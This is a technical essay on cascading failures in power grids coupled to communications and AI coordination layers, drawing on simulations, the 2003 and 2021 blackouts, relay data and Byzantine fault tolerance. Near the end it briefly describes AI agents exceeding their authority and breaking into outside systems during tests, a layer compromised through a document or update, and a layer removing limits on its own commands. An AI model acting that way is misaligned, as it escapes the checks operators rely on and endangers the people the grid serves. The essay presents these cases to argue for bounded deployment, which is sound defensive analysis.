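A later trial in London tested faster responses. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 96 processors that drew 130 kilowatts and ran for five days. The grid operator National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent it 22 requests based on past events. In a replay of a 2019 lightning strike, the cluster had no warning and cut its power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds. In other tests, it held cuts of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours. It met all of its more than 200 power targets, and its most important jobs ran at nearly full speed.

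That 40-second response is much faster than the one in the Italian blackout of 2003, when a request to cut imports by 300 megawatts took ten minutes to have an effect, and the cut was too small anyway. Data centres drawing 1,000 megawatts could cut 300 megawatts in 40 seconds if they all responded like the London cluster. But together they would be almost 8,000 times the cluster's size, and Williams and colleagues note that large sites would also have to coordinate cooling and other equipment. Emerald AI, which makes the control software, employs most of the researchers in both trials. The events in London were also replays, so they show how computers respond to a request but not whether the response would stop a cascade.

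In a third test, Williams and colleagues limited the power of an 80-processor cluster in Ashburn, Virginia, for three hours, and software sent some of the cluster's requests to an identical one in Chicago. The first response to users in Ashburn took about 30 milliseconds longer, and the Chicago cluster's power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. A benchmarking tool generated the requests, although the paper's introduction refers to live traffic.

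The extra 3.1 kilowatts is tiny, but it shows that computing links the loads on two regions' power supplies in a way that no map of transmission lines would include. As with A and B in the table, this link helps Virginia only while Chicago has spare capacity. If the coordination layer ran in the same data centres, operators would have to put its control tasks in the tier that tolerates no delay. Otherwise, an electricity shortage would slow the computers managing it.

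## Central control during a cascade, and what happens when it is lost

A control centre does nothing useful in a percolation model, so a substation's link to it can only do harm. Real operators build such links because a control centre can stop a cascade, for instance by cutting some demand before overloaded lines trip. Korkali and colleagues simulated both this benefit and the added dependence. More coupling between the grid and its control network made the grid safer in two variants of their model but more fragile in a third. The third variant differed mainly because its substations shut down when they lose contact.

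### A control centre for the Polish grid

The simulation uses the 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. Its communications network is a copy of the grid with 10 percent of the links rewired at random, and the control centre sits at the node that lies on the most shortest paths between other nodes. The coupling fraction q is the share of substations with a link to their local communications node. A run goes as follows:

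1. Random failures remove 5 percent of the grid's nodes, and the power they carried shifts to other lines.
2. If the grid has split, local controls balance supply and demand in each piece. Generators change their output by up to 5 percent of their rating. If that isn't enough, customers or generators disconnect.
3. Once per simulated minute, the control centre collects measurements from every substation it can reach, calculates which cuts in load and generation would relieve the overloaded lines, and sends the commands.
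4. The most overloaded line trips. The process repeats from step 2 until no line is overloaded or 30 simulated minutes have passed.

In step 3, the control centre minimizes

load cut + 100 × remaining overload,

subject to the equations that determine how electricity flows. The factor of 100 makes a large cut worthwhile if it relieves a line, and other values gave much the same results. The control centre can only reduce load and generation, not raise them, and only at substations it can reach.

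For each setting, the researchers ran 1,000 random disturbances and recorded how often the grid still served at least half its original demand. The variants make different assumptions about what fails when the other network fails.

| Variant | Substation that loses contact | Communications node whose substation loses load | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Runs on local controls | Keeps working | Always helps |
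| Intermediate | Runs on local controls | Fails with a probability equal to the share of local load lost | Always helps |
| Vulnerable | Its generators and customers disconnect | Fails | Always hurts |

At q = 0 the control centre reaches no substations, so all three variants match a grid that has only local controls. As q increases to full coupling, robustness rises steadily in the first two variants and falls steadily in the third. The percolation model, run on the same grid, also did best with no coupling. Unlike the linked sandpiles, none of these models does best at an intermediate level of coupling.

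The benefit does not depend on Poland's layout. Korkali and colleagues built four artificial networks with the same number of nodes and links, including a square lattice and a network with a few large hubs. On all four, the fully coupled intermediate variant was more robust than the grid without a control centre.

### Why one assumption decides the result

The first section's example of a town fed by three power lines shows why the response to lost contact matters. When one line fails, the town loses 10 megawatts if a controller cuts demand in time and all 90 if nobody does. The table extends the example to outages of the coordination layer, with losses in megawatts.

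| Event | No layer | Layer, and the substation runs without it | Layer, and the substation trips without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line fails while the layer works | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| One line fails while the layer is down | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| The layer goes down while all lines work | 0 | 0 | 90 |

If the substation can run without the layer, an outage of the layer only removes its benefit, and the town never does worse than it would have with no layer. If the substation trips when the layer goes down, the outage blacks out a town whose power lines are intact. The layer then saves 80 megawatts each time a line fails and loses 90 each time it goes down by itself, so it is a net benefit only if line failures outnumber layer outages by more than nine to eight.

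In Korkali and colleagues' vulnerable variant, the cascade itself disables communications nodes, and each loss can take down substations that would have survived the overloads.

The paper is inconsistent about how the vulnerable and intermediate variants differ. According to the methods section, the vulnerable variant adds only the rule that a power node fails when its communications node fails. But according to a figure caption, power failures also always disable communications, which would be a second difference.

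*Robustness of interdependent power grid and communication networks to cascading failures*, by Ghasemi and de Meer, offers a cleaner comparison because it changes only what a power node does when it loses contact. Under weak interdependence, the node stays connected as a fixed load or generator that the control centre can't adjust. Under strong interdependence, it disconnects from the grid. Ghasemi and de Meer removed lines at random from two standard test grids, with 118 and 300 nodes. In their model, communications nodes can also overload when traffic reroutes through them.

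When 5 percent of the smaller grid's lines were removed and interdependence was weak, more coupling steadily reduced the unserved load. When interdependence was strong, more coupling helped only up to a threshold, beyond which it had no further benefit or did harm. The harm was greater when communications nodes could carry only 10 percent more than their normal traffic, rather than 30 percent more, because congestion disabled more of them and each disabled node also disabled a power node. When more than 5 percent of the lines failed, extra coupling helped even under strong interdependence.

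These results agree with the town example, in which a layer can be worth having even if substations trip without it, but they may overstate the benefits of central control. In Ghasemi and de Meer's model, a part of the grid loses all power if the control centre can't balance it using the nodes it can reach. This assumption makes a grid with little coupling do badly, whereas Korkali and colleagues' local controls give such a grid a chance to recover.

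### Passive loss of control

When a control centre can no longer monitor or command nodes that are still running, the consequences depend on how well local controls work on their own, how much of the grid is out of contact and what the equipment does in the meantime.

*Modeling the Impact of Communication Loss on the Power Grid* (Parandehgheibi, Turitsyn and Modiano, 2015) uses data from the Italian grid to model what happens when some generators fail and, at the same time, part of the grid loses contact with the control centre. The modelled grid has 310 junctions, 113 generating units and 97 loads. Generators in the part that loses contact still respond to the grid's frequency, which drops when demand exceeds supply. At the standard setting on a 60-hertz grid, a drop of 0.3 hertz makes a generator raise its output by 10 percent. Automatic relays disconnect customers if the frequency falls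 too far, disconnect generators if it rises too far, and open overloaded lines.

The control centre can't adjust anything inside the area that is out of contact, but it can isolate the area by opening the lines along its border. In a single example with 10 failed power nodes, the grid lost 6 percent of its load with full communications and 23 percent with partial communications.

Across 100 scenarios for each setting, the grid served less load as more nodes lost contact. For the same number of lost nodes, it served less when they were adjacent than when they were scattered, because a large block contains many generators and customers, and losing it removes more load. When local controls kept every area that had lost contact stable, the grid served almost as much load as with full communications. Most of the lost load came from cases in which at least one area became unstable.

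The researchers also tested whether equipment that loses contact should hold its last output or switch off. Holding was better in most cases, by 7 percent on average. Where switching off was better, the average advantage was 8 percent, and these cases became more common as the damage or the area without contact grew. If the equipment in an area holds its last output and the area can't balance itself, the control centre has to isolate it, and the rest of the grid can no longer use its lines. If everything in the area switches off, its lines can still carry power to other areas.

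No single fallback is therefore best for every emergency, but engineers have to choose one in advance because the layer can't send new instructions after it loses contact. A more flexible design would let local controllers choose between the two fallbacks using their own measurements.

Central control may also lose contact with the grid most often during the worst outages. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (Ganbold, Webster and Roy, 2026) builds regional disaster scenarios from about 1.4 million county-level records of US power outages. In the scenarios with the highest impact, communications equipment failed at 2.5 times the rate of power nodes. The records cover only power outages, so this ratio comes from the simulation's rules about which equipment depends on which.

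### Which loads the controller must spare

A control centre that cuts demand to save the grid can cut off its own power supply. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, simulated this on random networks with 500 nodes each. They assumed a power node fails if it loses contact while the grid is under stress, as in the vulnerable variant.

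Their first control policy makes the smallest cuts that relieve all overloaded lines, but some of the loads it disconnects supply communications nodes. When these nodes stop, the generators they control fail, and the policy has to make more cuts. It could not save the system if more than 10 percent of the nodes failed at the start.

A second policy works in two phases:

1. It identifies the nodes that will fail whatever the control centre does, because they have lost every path to a generator or a control centre.
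2. It then makes the smallest cuts that relieve the overloads and leave every remaining communications node with enough power.

With the second policy, the grid served almost as much load as a grid that needed no communications. A controller that protected its own supply avoided most of the damage, even under the assumption that made coupling harmful in the Polish simulation.

The communications network was easy to protect in this test because it used only one ten-thousandth of the total load. The grid served less load as that share rose, so a coordination layer running in large data centres would be harder to protect than a network of routers. Supplying each communications node from several power nodes helped. The averages in these further tests exclude networks that no policy could have saved.

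Making the smallest possible cut can also leave lines running close to their limits, where the next failure may overload them. Ghasemi and de Meer therefore added a penalty for any line above 80 percent of its capacity. On the 118-node grid with half of the nodes coupled, the penalty reduced the average unserved load from 35 to 31 percent under strong interdependence and from 30 to 25 percent under weak interdependence. Severe cascades became rarer, while small and medium ones became more common.

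### The alarm failure of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. One of its direct causes, according to the official findings described by The Register (2004), was a silent failure of the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. Its control room received no new alarms after 14:14. More than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the software, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids.

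According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had touched trees and gone out of service, and they took no action that might have contained the failure. The final, fast cascade took less than five minutes. The US energy secretary called the blackout largely preventable, but said nothing could have stopped it once it had grown beyond a certain size.

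This was a passive loss of control. The alarm failure itself disconnected no customers, and the grid kept running on local controls. But the operators missed the period when a modest cut might have been enough.

Korkali and colleagues' simulations assume that the control centre can identify the substations it can't reach and leave them out of its calculation. FirstEnergy's operators did not know that they were missing information, because a failed alarm system produces no alarms, just as a working one does when nothing is wrong. NERC notes that if they had known, they could have warned neighbouring companies and MISO, the regional grid coordinator, although no procedure specifically required it.

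A coordination layer that checked the grid every minute could have noticed each lost line within about a minute, but only if it had its own measurements. A layer that relied on FirstEnergy's alarm software would have missed the same events. MISO's separate monitoring system had been ineffective since 12:15 because its input data were inaccurate. A second monitor therefore helps only if its data and software do not fail along with the first. A regular test signal would have revealed the alarm failure without any AI.

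### Gas and electricity in Texas, February 2021

During the winter storm of February 2021, central control by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, probably prevented a complete blackout of the grid, but it also cut power to some of the facilities that supplied power stations with gas. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by FERC (the US federal energy regulator) and NERC, is the official account.

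Early on 15 February, power stations were failing in the cold and the grid's frequency was falling. ERCOT's operators had nine minutes to prevent another 17,000 megawatts of generation from tripping automatically, which could have brought down the whole grid. They ordered local companies to disconnect customers, and the frequency left the danger zone after more than four minutes. The ordered cuts lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 people died during the storm, most from causes connected to the power outages.

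Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, and many Texan power stations need gas. According to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), most of the gas facilities surveyed had no protection from the ordered power cuts, which contributed to the fall in gas production. The cuts caused the same problem as Parandehgheibi and colleagues' first policy, with gas facilities in place of communications nodes.

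Two invented numbers illustrate how such a loop can grow. Suppose gas facilities use 1 percent of all electricity and each megawatt cut from them removes 50 megawatts of generation. A cut of 1,000 megawatts, spread evenly over all customers, takes 10 megawatts from gas facilities and so removes 500 megawatts of generation. The operators then have to cut another 500, which removes 250 more, and so on. The branching factor is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and the cuts add up to 1,000/(1 − 0.5) = 2,000 megawatts. If the operators exempt gas facilities, the total stays at 1,000.

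A layer with data from both sectors could have broken this loop, but it could not have prevented the crisis. Gas production began to fall around 7 February, about a week before ERCOT ordered its first cuts. Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, frozen equipment caused 44 percent of power station failures, and gas supply problems caused 27 percent. The ordered cuts caused an unknown share of those gas supply problems, because the weather also froze wells and cut power to gas facilities. No controller could have imported much more electricity either. ERCOT's links to other grids can carry just over 1,000 megawatts, whereas MISO drew nearly 13,000 from its eastern neighbours.

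Much of the preventable harm could also have been avoided without AI. With a complete list of critical gas facilities, drawn up before the storm, the local companies would have known which circuits to keep on. A coordination layer could have done more by tracking which wells supplied which power stations as conditions changed, but it would have needed current data from many gas companies, and that kind of cooperation was lacking. In FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations*, NERC's president says that the gas and electricity systems need substantially better coordination.

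Texas also shows how central control can use up the local backup. The cuts were so large that operators had to switch off circuits normally reserved for automatic disconnection when frequency drops. If ERCOT had then lost contact with the local companies, the automatic relays would have had less load to shed. The simulations treat local protection as a separate safeguard, but in a long emergency the control centre may already have used part of it.

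### From an optimizer to a learned controller

The control centres in these simulations solve an optimization problem from the current measurements each time, without using AI. This can be slow on a large grid, and Ghasemi and de Meer simplified theirs for some experiments to run enough cases in the time available.

A learned controller does most of its computation in advance. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries actions in many simulated emergencies and learns to choose those that keep the most customers supplied. In a real emergency, it can then choose an action almost at once. This speed matters if operators have nine minutes to act, and even more if a cascade takes less than five.

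The main weakness of a learned controller is handling emergencies unlike those in its training. The region's largest comparable cold-weather event before 2021 caused 14,702 megawatts of unplanned outages, in 2011. The 2021 event caused 65,622 megawatts. A controller trained only on past events would have faced a loss more than four times as large as any of its examples. Engineers can simulate worse storms, but only those they think of, and many operators' plans left out the feedback loop between power cuts and gas supply.

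An optimizer is less prone to this problem because its equations apply to a grid in any state, including one that has never occurred. If no acceptable action exists, the calculation shows this, whereas a learned controller still produces an action, which may overload lines that were safe. Engineers can test each proposed action against the power-flow equations before sending it, and switch to an optimizer or local controls if the action fails the test. This check is much faster than a full optimization, but it depends on accurate grid data.

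An optimizer therefore produced the benefits in the Polish, Italian and 118-node simulations. A learned controller would provide the same benefits only to the extent that its actions matched the optimizer's during severe and unfamiliar cascades. None of these studies tested whether they would.

### Good data, and only two sectors

An optimizer also needs accurate data. The simulated control centres receive correct measurements, and in the Italian study these arrive without delay. In the 2021 storm, 81 percent of freeze-related failures at power stations occurred at temperatures above the minimum that owners said the stations were designed for. A coordination layer using those ratings would have planned to rely on generation that was about to be lost.

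Most of the models also leave out the swings in frequency and voltage in the seconds after a command. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay note that in 2003 many generators tripped because of swings that followed deliberate load cuts. A cut that balances the grid in a model can still cause further failures in practice if it is too large or too sudden.

The simulations mostly start from random damage, so they reveal little about the worst case. An earlier paper, *Robustness of Interdependent Networks*, looks for the smallest set of failures that would black out both a grid and its communications network. When dependency runs only one way, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly for every large network. Planners then have to rely on approximate searches, which may miss a dangerous combination of failures. Ghasemi and de Meer also assume the control centre never fails, although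 an AI layer's data centres depend on the grid.

All of these models cover power and communications but not logistics or finance, which is their largest gap. A substation keeps carrying current without commands, but payments don't continue by default. If a bank's system needs the layer's approval for each payment, an outage of the layer stops payments altogether, as in the vulnerable variant. Finance would behave more like the intermediate variant only if banks kept simple local rules, such as approving small payments up to a daily limit. Freight is somewhere in between, since a lorry can finish its current route without new orders but a port can't plan next week's arrivals without them.

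With four sectors, the control centre would also need a common measure of loss. Korkali and colleagues' optimizer weights every megawatt equally. That would have been a poor measure even of the power cuts in Texas, where the city of Denton lost its gas supply and then had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. Losing a megawatt at a pumping station or a gas plant does far more harm than losing one at an empty office, and an optimizer that covered finance and freight would also have to weigh lost power against delayed wages and late deliveries of medicine.

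## Wrong commands from a control layer that is still working

The control centres in those simulations send either useful commands or none. Active misoperation, in which a coordination layer keeps working but sends harmful commands, is also possible.

Suppose two identical power lines, each with a limit of 60 megawatts, together carry 80 megawatts to a town. If one trips, a working controller cuts demand by 20 megawatts so that the other line can carry the remaining 60. If the controller sends no command, the second line overloads and trips too, and the town loses all 80 megawatts. A controller that sends wrong commands can black out the town even when both lines are sound. If it raises the flow to 130 megawatts, each line has to carry 65, and both trip.

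| State of the controller | Loss if no line fails (MW) | Loss if one line fails (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 20 |
| Silent | 0 | 80 |
| Sending the wrong command | 80 | 80 |

Active misoperation can do damage on its own, whereas passive loss of control does damage only if a second event happens while the controller is silent. Suppose a line trips twice a year on average and the controller is silent 1 percent of the time. If the two are independent, a trip coincides with a silent period about once in 50 years. A controller that sends a command every minute sends about 26 million commands in those 50 years. If each coincidence causes a blackout, a single command that causes one would do so as often as all the silent periods combined.

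On a real transmission grid, the difference is usually larger. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) explains that operators must be able to lose any one line or generator and still supply their customers, a rule known as the N-1 criterion. A silent controller therefore does harm only after at least two other failures. A wrong command can remove several components at once, which the criterion doesn't cover.

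Wrong commands from the layer can also make each failure cause more further failures. If they raise the branching factor from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, a fault that strikes one node in each of the four infrastructures leads to 40 failures on average instead of 20.

### What North American records show

Grid operators monitor and control their equipment through software called an energy management system. According to NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025), operators in North America reported 42 significant failures of these systems in 2024, and none cut off customers, generation or transmission lines. In 27 cases, a control room completely lost the ability to monitor or control its grid. One company, for example, entered the wrong time settings when it replaced a failed satellite clock. Over the five years to 2024, the average system outage lasted 77 minutes.

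These figures fit the two-line example, since silence is usually harmless when nothing else goes wrong. FirstEnergy's alarm failure in 2003 was an exception because its lines were touching trees at the same time.

The best records of wrong commands come from protective relays, which detect a fault on a line and open a switch to isolate it. Engineers count a misoperation when a relay fails to act, acts late or acts when it should not. The count includes some silent failures, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* reports that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category.

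NERC recorded 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 relay operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6 percent, down from 6.4 percent in 2020. In the Northeast, the rate rose from 7.4 to 12.3 percent, partly because of flooding and repeated failures of the same equipment. About half of the misoperations there have historically occurred with no fault on the grid, so they needed no earlier event to trigger them. WECC, which oversees reliability in the West, reported a rate of 4.3 percent for the last quarter of 2025. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projects a 2025 rate for the Midwest close to the previous year's 6 percent.

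These rates would be a poor estimate of how often an AI layer sends wrong commands, because they count only the occasions when a relay acts or should have acted. A relay checks its measurements continuously and almost always does nothing, which is usually correct. The figures do show that even simple devices with fixed rules and decades of engineering behind them sometimes respond incorrectly. Human error, mostly incorrect settings, accounted for 43 percent of the misoperations in 2024.

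Misoperations also accompany many of the larger disturbances. NERC found them in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events it analysed for 2024, or 57 percent, and in 46 of 70 the year before. Misoperations would be common in these events even if they didn't help cause them, because a large disturbance makes many relays act. If 15 relays act in an event and each has a 5.6 percent chance of misoperating, at least one will do so 58 percent of the time. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that misoperations have historically made most cascading outages worse.

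### Hidden failures

A relay with a wrong setting can work normally for years because nothing puts the setting to the test. Then a nearby line fails, the current through the relay changes, and the relay disconnects a healthy line too. Engineers call such a defect a hidden failure. Models of hidden failures typically run as follows:

1. A line trips.
2. The relays near enough to be affected count as exposed.
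3. Each exposed relay disconnects its own line with a small probability, even if the line is not overloaded.
4. The model recalculates the flows, trips any overloaded lines and returns to step 2 for each new failure.

After thousands of runs, the researchers can estimate how often one fault grows into a large blackout. Suppose each failure exposes six relays, and each relay has a 2 percent chance of tripping wrongly. Hidden failures then add 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 to the branching factor. An initial factor of 0.8 would rise to 0.92, and the average cascade would grow from 5 failures to 12.5.

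Like a silent controller, a hidden failure does harm only after an earlier event, but it then disconnects equipment that would have survived. It also undermines the N-1 criterion, because it can turn the loss of one line into the loss of two, and a grid that can survive losing any one line may not survive losing both.

Huang and colleagues argue that probabilistic models of relay failure, which draw on past blackouts, give some insight into how likely a cascade is but cannot represent how a particular grid behaves during one. Modeling that behavior requires a detailed simulation of generators, voltages and the time each relay takes to act.

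An AI controller can have a similar defect if it works well in ordinary conditions but responds badly to the unusual measurements that follow a fault. Sharing one model among several controllers would make their errors more likely to coincide. If six exposed relays each have an independent 2 percent chance of tripping wrongly after a fault, at least one does so after 11 percent of faults, and all six almost never do. If six controllers run the same model and receive similar inputs, they may all cause wrong trips together after 2 percent of faults. The average is 0.12 wrong trips per fault in both cases.

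### Why wrong units need more copies than silent ones

Distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together, shows how many more units a system needs to tolerate errors than to tolerate silence. If up to f units may stop, and the others can tell when one has, f + 1 units are enough because at least one is still working. If up to f units may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients, the classic result is that the system needs 3f + 1.

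Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), present this as a problem about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The same argument works for three controllers, one each for power, freight and communications. The power controller sends the other two an order, either "cut" or "hold", and they compare what they received. They must both follow the same order, and if the power controller is sound, it must be the order it sent. One of the three may be faulty:

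1. Suppose the power controller is sound and sends "cut" to both, but the communications controller is faulty and reports that it received "hold". The freight controller has to obey the power controller and cut.
2. Now suppose the power controller is faulty and sends "cut" to freight and "hold" to communications, which reports this correctly. The freight controller has received exactly the same messages as before, so it must cut again.
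3. By the same reasoning, the communications controller must obey the "hold" it received. The two sound controllers now do different things.

With a fourth controller, each recipient can compare three versions of the order and follow the majority. If the sender is sound, a single faulty recipient can corrupt only one of the three versions. If the sender is faulty, the three sound recipients all end up with the same three versions and reach the same decision. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors were enough to cope with a fault in one of them until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed otherwise.

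Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives unaltered, that the recipient knows who sent it and that a missing message can be detected. A cascade that damages the communications network can violate these assumptions by altering messages or by making their loss undetectable. The sender also controls the whole content of a message, so a faulty unit can misreport what another unit sent.

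If the power controller digitally signs its orders, the communications controller cannot forge one, and two conflicting signed orders prove that the power controller is at fault. With signatures and reliable delivery, the system can tolerate any number of faulty units when one unit sends an order to the rest. For a joint decision based on every unit's input, *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) gives a requirement of 2f + 1 units to tolerate f faulty ones. It gives the same figure for widely used systems that handle units that stop, because these systems don't assume that messages arrive on time.

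| Fault to withstand | Copies needed | One fault | Two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence that the other units can detect | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Silence that could be a delayed message | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Arbitrary errors, signed messages that arrive on time | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Arbitrary errors, unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

Protection against arbitrary errors also takes more communication. In Lamport and colleagues' basic method, a single order needs nine messages among four units and 156 among seven.

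An AI layer often has two bigger problems than the number of copies. First, the formulas assume that no more than f units are faulty, and a flaw in a shared model can break that assumption however many copies there are. Second, when the sender is faulty, the method guarantees only that the receivers agree. If a misoperating layer sends the same harmful order to all four infrastructures, they can agree on it and carry it out.

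### Missing and false commands on a larger network

The model of Scala and colleagues, in which the load of a failed line spreads over all surviving lines, extends the two-line example to a large network. Suppose damage removes a random share d of the lines. If the lines' capacities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each line starts with load l, the share s that survives satisfies

s = (1 − d)(1 − l/s).

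This has a solution only if l is at most (1 − d)/4, so the load the network can carry falls in proportion to the lines lost. In the table, the undamaged network's limit is 100 and its normal load is 80.

| Lines lost in a storm | Load lost, working controller | Load lost, silent controller | Increase in load that a false command needs to cause collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | More than 20 |
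| 10% | 0 | 0 | More than 10 |
| 30% | 10 | 80 | None |

In the last row, the network collapses unless the controller cuts load, so a false command that leaves the load at 80 does as much harm as no command. In the other rows, the network survives without a command, and a false one has to change the load substantially to cause a collapse, though a smaller change is enough when the grid is already damaged. An AI layer that controls only a few percent of demand could not make this network collapse on a normal day, but it might during a storm.

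Existing simulations of missing commands and wrong commands are hard to compare. Parandehgheibi, Turitsyn and Modiano's study of the Italian grid varies what equipment does when commands stop arriving, whereas the main studies of harmful changes in demand use other grids and different assumptions about protection. A fair test would simulate both failures on the same grid, with the same relays and the same initial damage.

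### The dispute over coordinated changes in demand

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated a sudden, coordinated change in electricity demand, which is similar to a false command from a coordination layer. In the simulations, an attacker gained control of many internet-connected appliances with high power consumption. The outcomes included local outages and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. According to Huang and colleagues, a 1 percent rise in demand on a model of the Polish grid caused 263 lines to fail and affected 86 percent of the load.

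Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis using a more detailed model of a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes. Their results were much less alarming, because a blackout of the whole grid was very difficult to cause. The most severe cases split the grid into three or more parts or made it disconnect some customers.

The difference came largely from two protections:

- The relays that disconnect customers when frequency falls can restore the balance before generators trip, and they spare hospitals and other critical users. Soltan and colleagues' simulations did not include them.
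- A relay on an overloaded line waits before it acts, and the wait is shorter for a larger overload. A model that removes every overloaded line immediately can produce a cascade that real equipment would have had time to avoid.

The protections contain the damage but don't prevent it. Customers still lose power when relays disconnect them, and Huang and colleagues note that each separated part of the grid is more vulnerable to the next failure.

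*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) questioned whether the existing protections are always enough and concluded that an adversary with better knowledge of the grid could mount more sophisticated attacks. Cardenas also co-wrote the more reassuring 2019 paper, so the disagreement is mainly over how much the adversary knows.

The later assumption is more relevant to a coordination layer. A layer that dispatched power stations and scheduled vehicle charging would already have detailed information about the grid and permission to change demand. However, a simple error is less likely than a deliberate attack to hit the grid at its weakest point.

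Large changes in demand already happen without an attack. In 2025, data centres twice cut their own consumption by more than 1,000 megawatts, and many smaller cuts exceeded 100 megawatts, according to the American Public Power Association's (2026) report on NERC's latest annual review. NERC still judged that the North American grid performed reliably that year.

Operators can also prepare for sudden changes in demand. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* describes algorithms that set generators' output so that no line overloads immediately after any change in demand within a given range. It also offers a way to check in advance whether operators could clear temporary overloads quickly enough. But if the AI layer sets the generators' output, a fault in the layer could remove the safety margin and cause the change in demand at the same time, so the safety calculation would need to run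 on separate software.

### Where wrong commands come from

Bad data is one of several possible causes of the harmful command to raise the flow from 80 to 130 megawatts in the two-line example. If faulty meters report half the real flow, the controller's figures show 40 megawatts on lines that can carry 120, so an increase of 50 appears safe.

A layer that covers more systems can receive bad data from more sources. NERC reports that many grid companies have expanded their computer models to include neighbouring grids. This lets them monitor outages elsewhere but also exposes them to inaccurate measurements and outdated maps of other companies' equipment. Problems with these external models were the main reason failures of two important analysis tools rose from six in 2023 to ten in 2024. A layer that used data from power, logistics, finance and communications would depend on many more outside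 organizations.

A controller can also issue wrong commands because its objective is wrong. Suppose it earns one point for each megawatt delivered and loses half a point for each megawatt of overload. Raising the flow to 130 megawatts gains 50 points, while overloading two lines by 5 megawatts each loses only 5. The controller therefore raises the flow, as its designers specified, with accurate data and no software fault. A penalty of more than one point per megawatt would make it stop at 120 megawatts, the lines' combined limit. Korkali and colleagues use a penalty of 100, well above that threshold.

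An attacker could also compromise the layer, for instance through a model update or a document it consults. Thapa and colleagues warn of "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without approval, for example to troubleshoot equipment or write code. An organization cannot easily check or restrict a tool it doesn't know its staff are using.

Finally, an AI agent may exceed its authority. For example, a grid company might ask an agent only to recommend a change in demand, but the agent might make the change itself if its account allows it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

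These causes need different remedies, since better meters don't correct a bad objective and a well-chosen objective doesn't keep out an attacker. But they can all produce the same command, so a device at the power line can block it without identifying the cause.

### What local limits can and cannot stop

Suppose a simple device next to the two lines rejects any command that would put more than 60 megawatts on either of them. It blocks the increase to 130 megawatts whether the cause is a faulty meter in the control centre, a bad objective, an attacker or an agent without authority. The device needs its own measurements, because if it uses the same faulty meters as the layer, it accepts the command.

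It also needs to respond to the current state of the lines. A fixed limit of 120 megawatts on the total flow is safe while both lines work, but far too high once one has tripped.

Local limits are weaker against combinations of commands. Suppose ten substations each allow the layer to raise demand by up to 10 megawatts, but the line that supplies them has room for only 60 more. If the layer requests the full increase everywhere, every substation accepts, and the line has to carry another 100 megawatts. An operator could lower each substation's limit to 6 megawatts, which would be safe but would prevent one substation from using room that the others don't need. A separate check on the total would avoid this waste, but it would be a shared system that could also fail.

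Harmful combinations of commands across sectors are harder to catch because each sector's limits protect only its own equipment. Suppose a blackout has left hundreds of phone masts running on generators, and the layer sends the available fuel lorries elsewhere. The masts go dead when their fuel runs out, but no freight rule blocks the plan because every lorry stays within its weight limit and follows a legal route.

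A limit also doesn't help when the layer fails to send a needed command. If one of the two lines trips and the layer leaves demand at 80 megawatts, there is no command to reject. The town then depends on automatic devices that can disconnect customers without instructions from the layer.

Limiting how fast the layer can change the flow gives operators time to intervene. If the layer can raise the flow by only 10 megawatts a minute, it takes four minutes to go from 80 megawatts to the combined limit of 120. But the same rate limit would stretch an emergency cut of 20 megawatts over two minutes, which might be too slow. Designers can allow faster cuts than increases, but cuts still need a rate limit because a sudden cut can trip generators.

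Every limit can also block a command that the grid needs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a device stops 99 percent of harmful commands but wrongly rejects 1 percent of emergency cuts. A line trips twice a year, each trip requires an emergency cut, and a blackout follows whenever a harmful command gets through or a needed cut is rejected. If the layer sends one harmful command a year, the device reduces blackouts from one a year to about one in 33 years. If the layer sends one harmful command a century, the device doubles the number of blackouts, from one in 100 years to about one in 50. The device reduces blackouts only if harmful commands occur more often than about once in 50 years.

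The limits must also be outside the layer's control. In Thapa and colleagues' hypothetical case of the corrupted grid assistant, the unsafe action may include changing protection settings. An AI layer with permission to adjust relays could remove the limits on its own commands, or leave a wrong setting that stays hidden until the next fault.

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it can do. The measures include narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, isolation from other systems, human approval and the ability to reverse changes. Some of these suit slow decisions better than fast ones. Staff can review tomorrow's freight schedule and withdraw it if it is wrong, but relays act within milliseconds, too fast for staff to review, and a grid may take days to restart after a total blackout.

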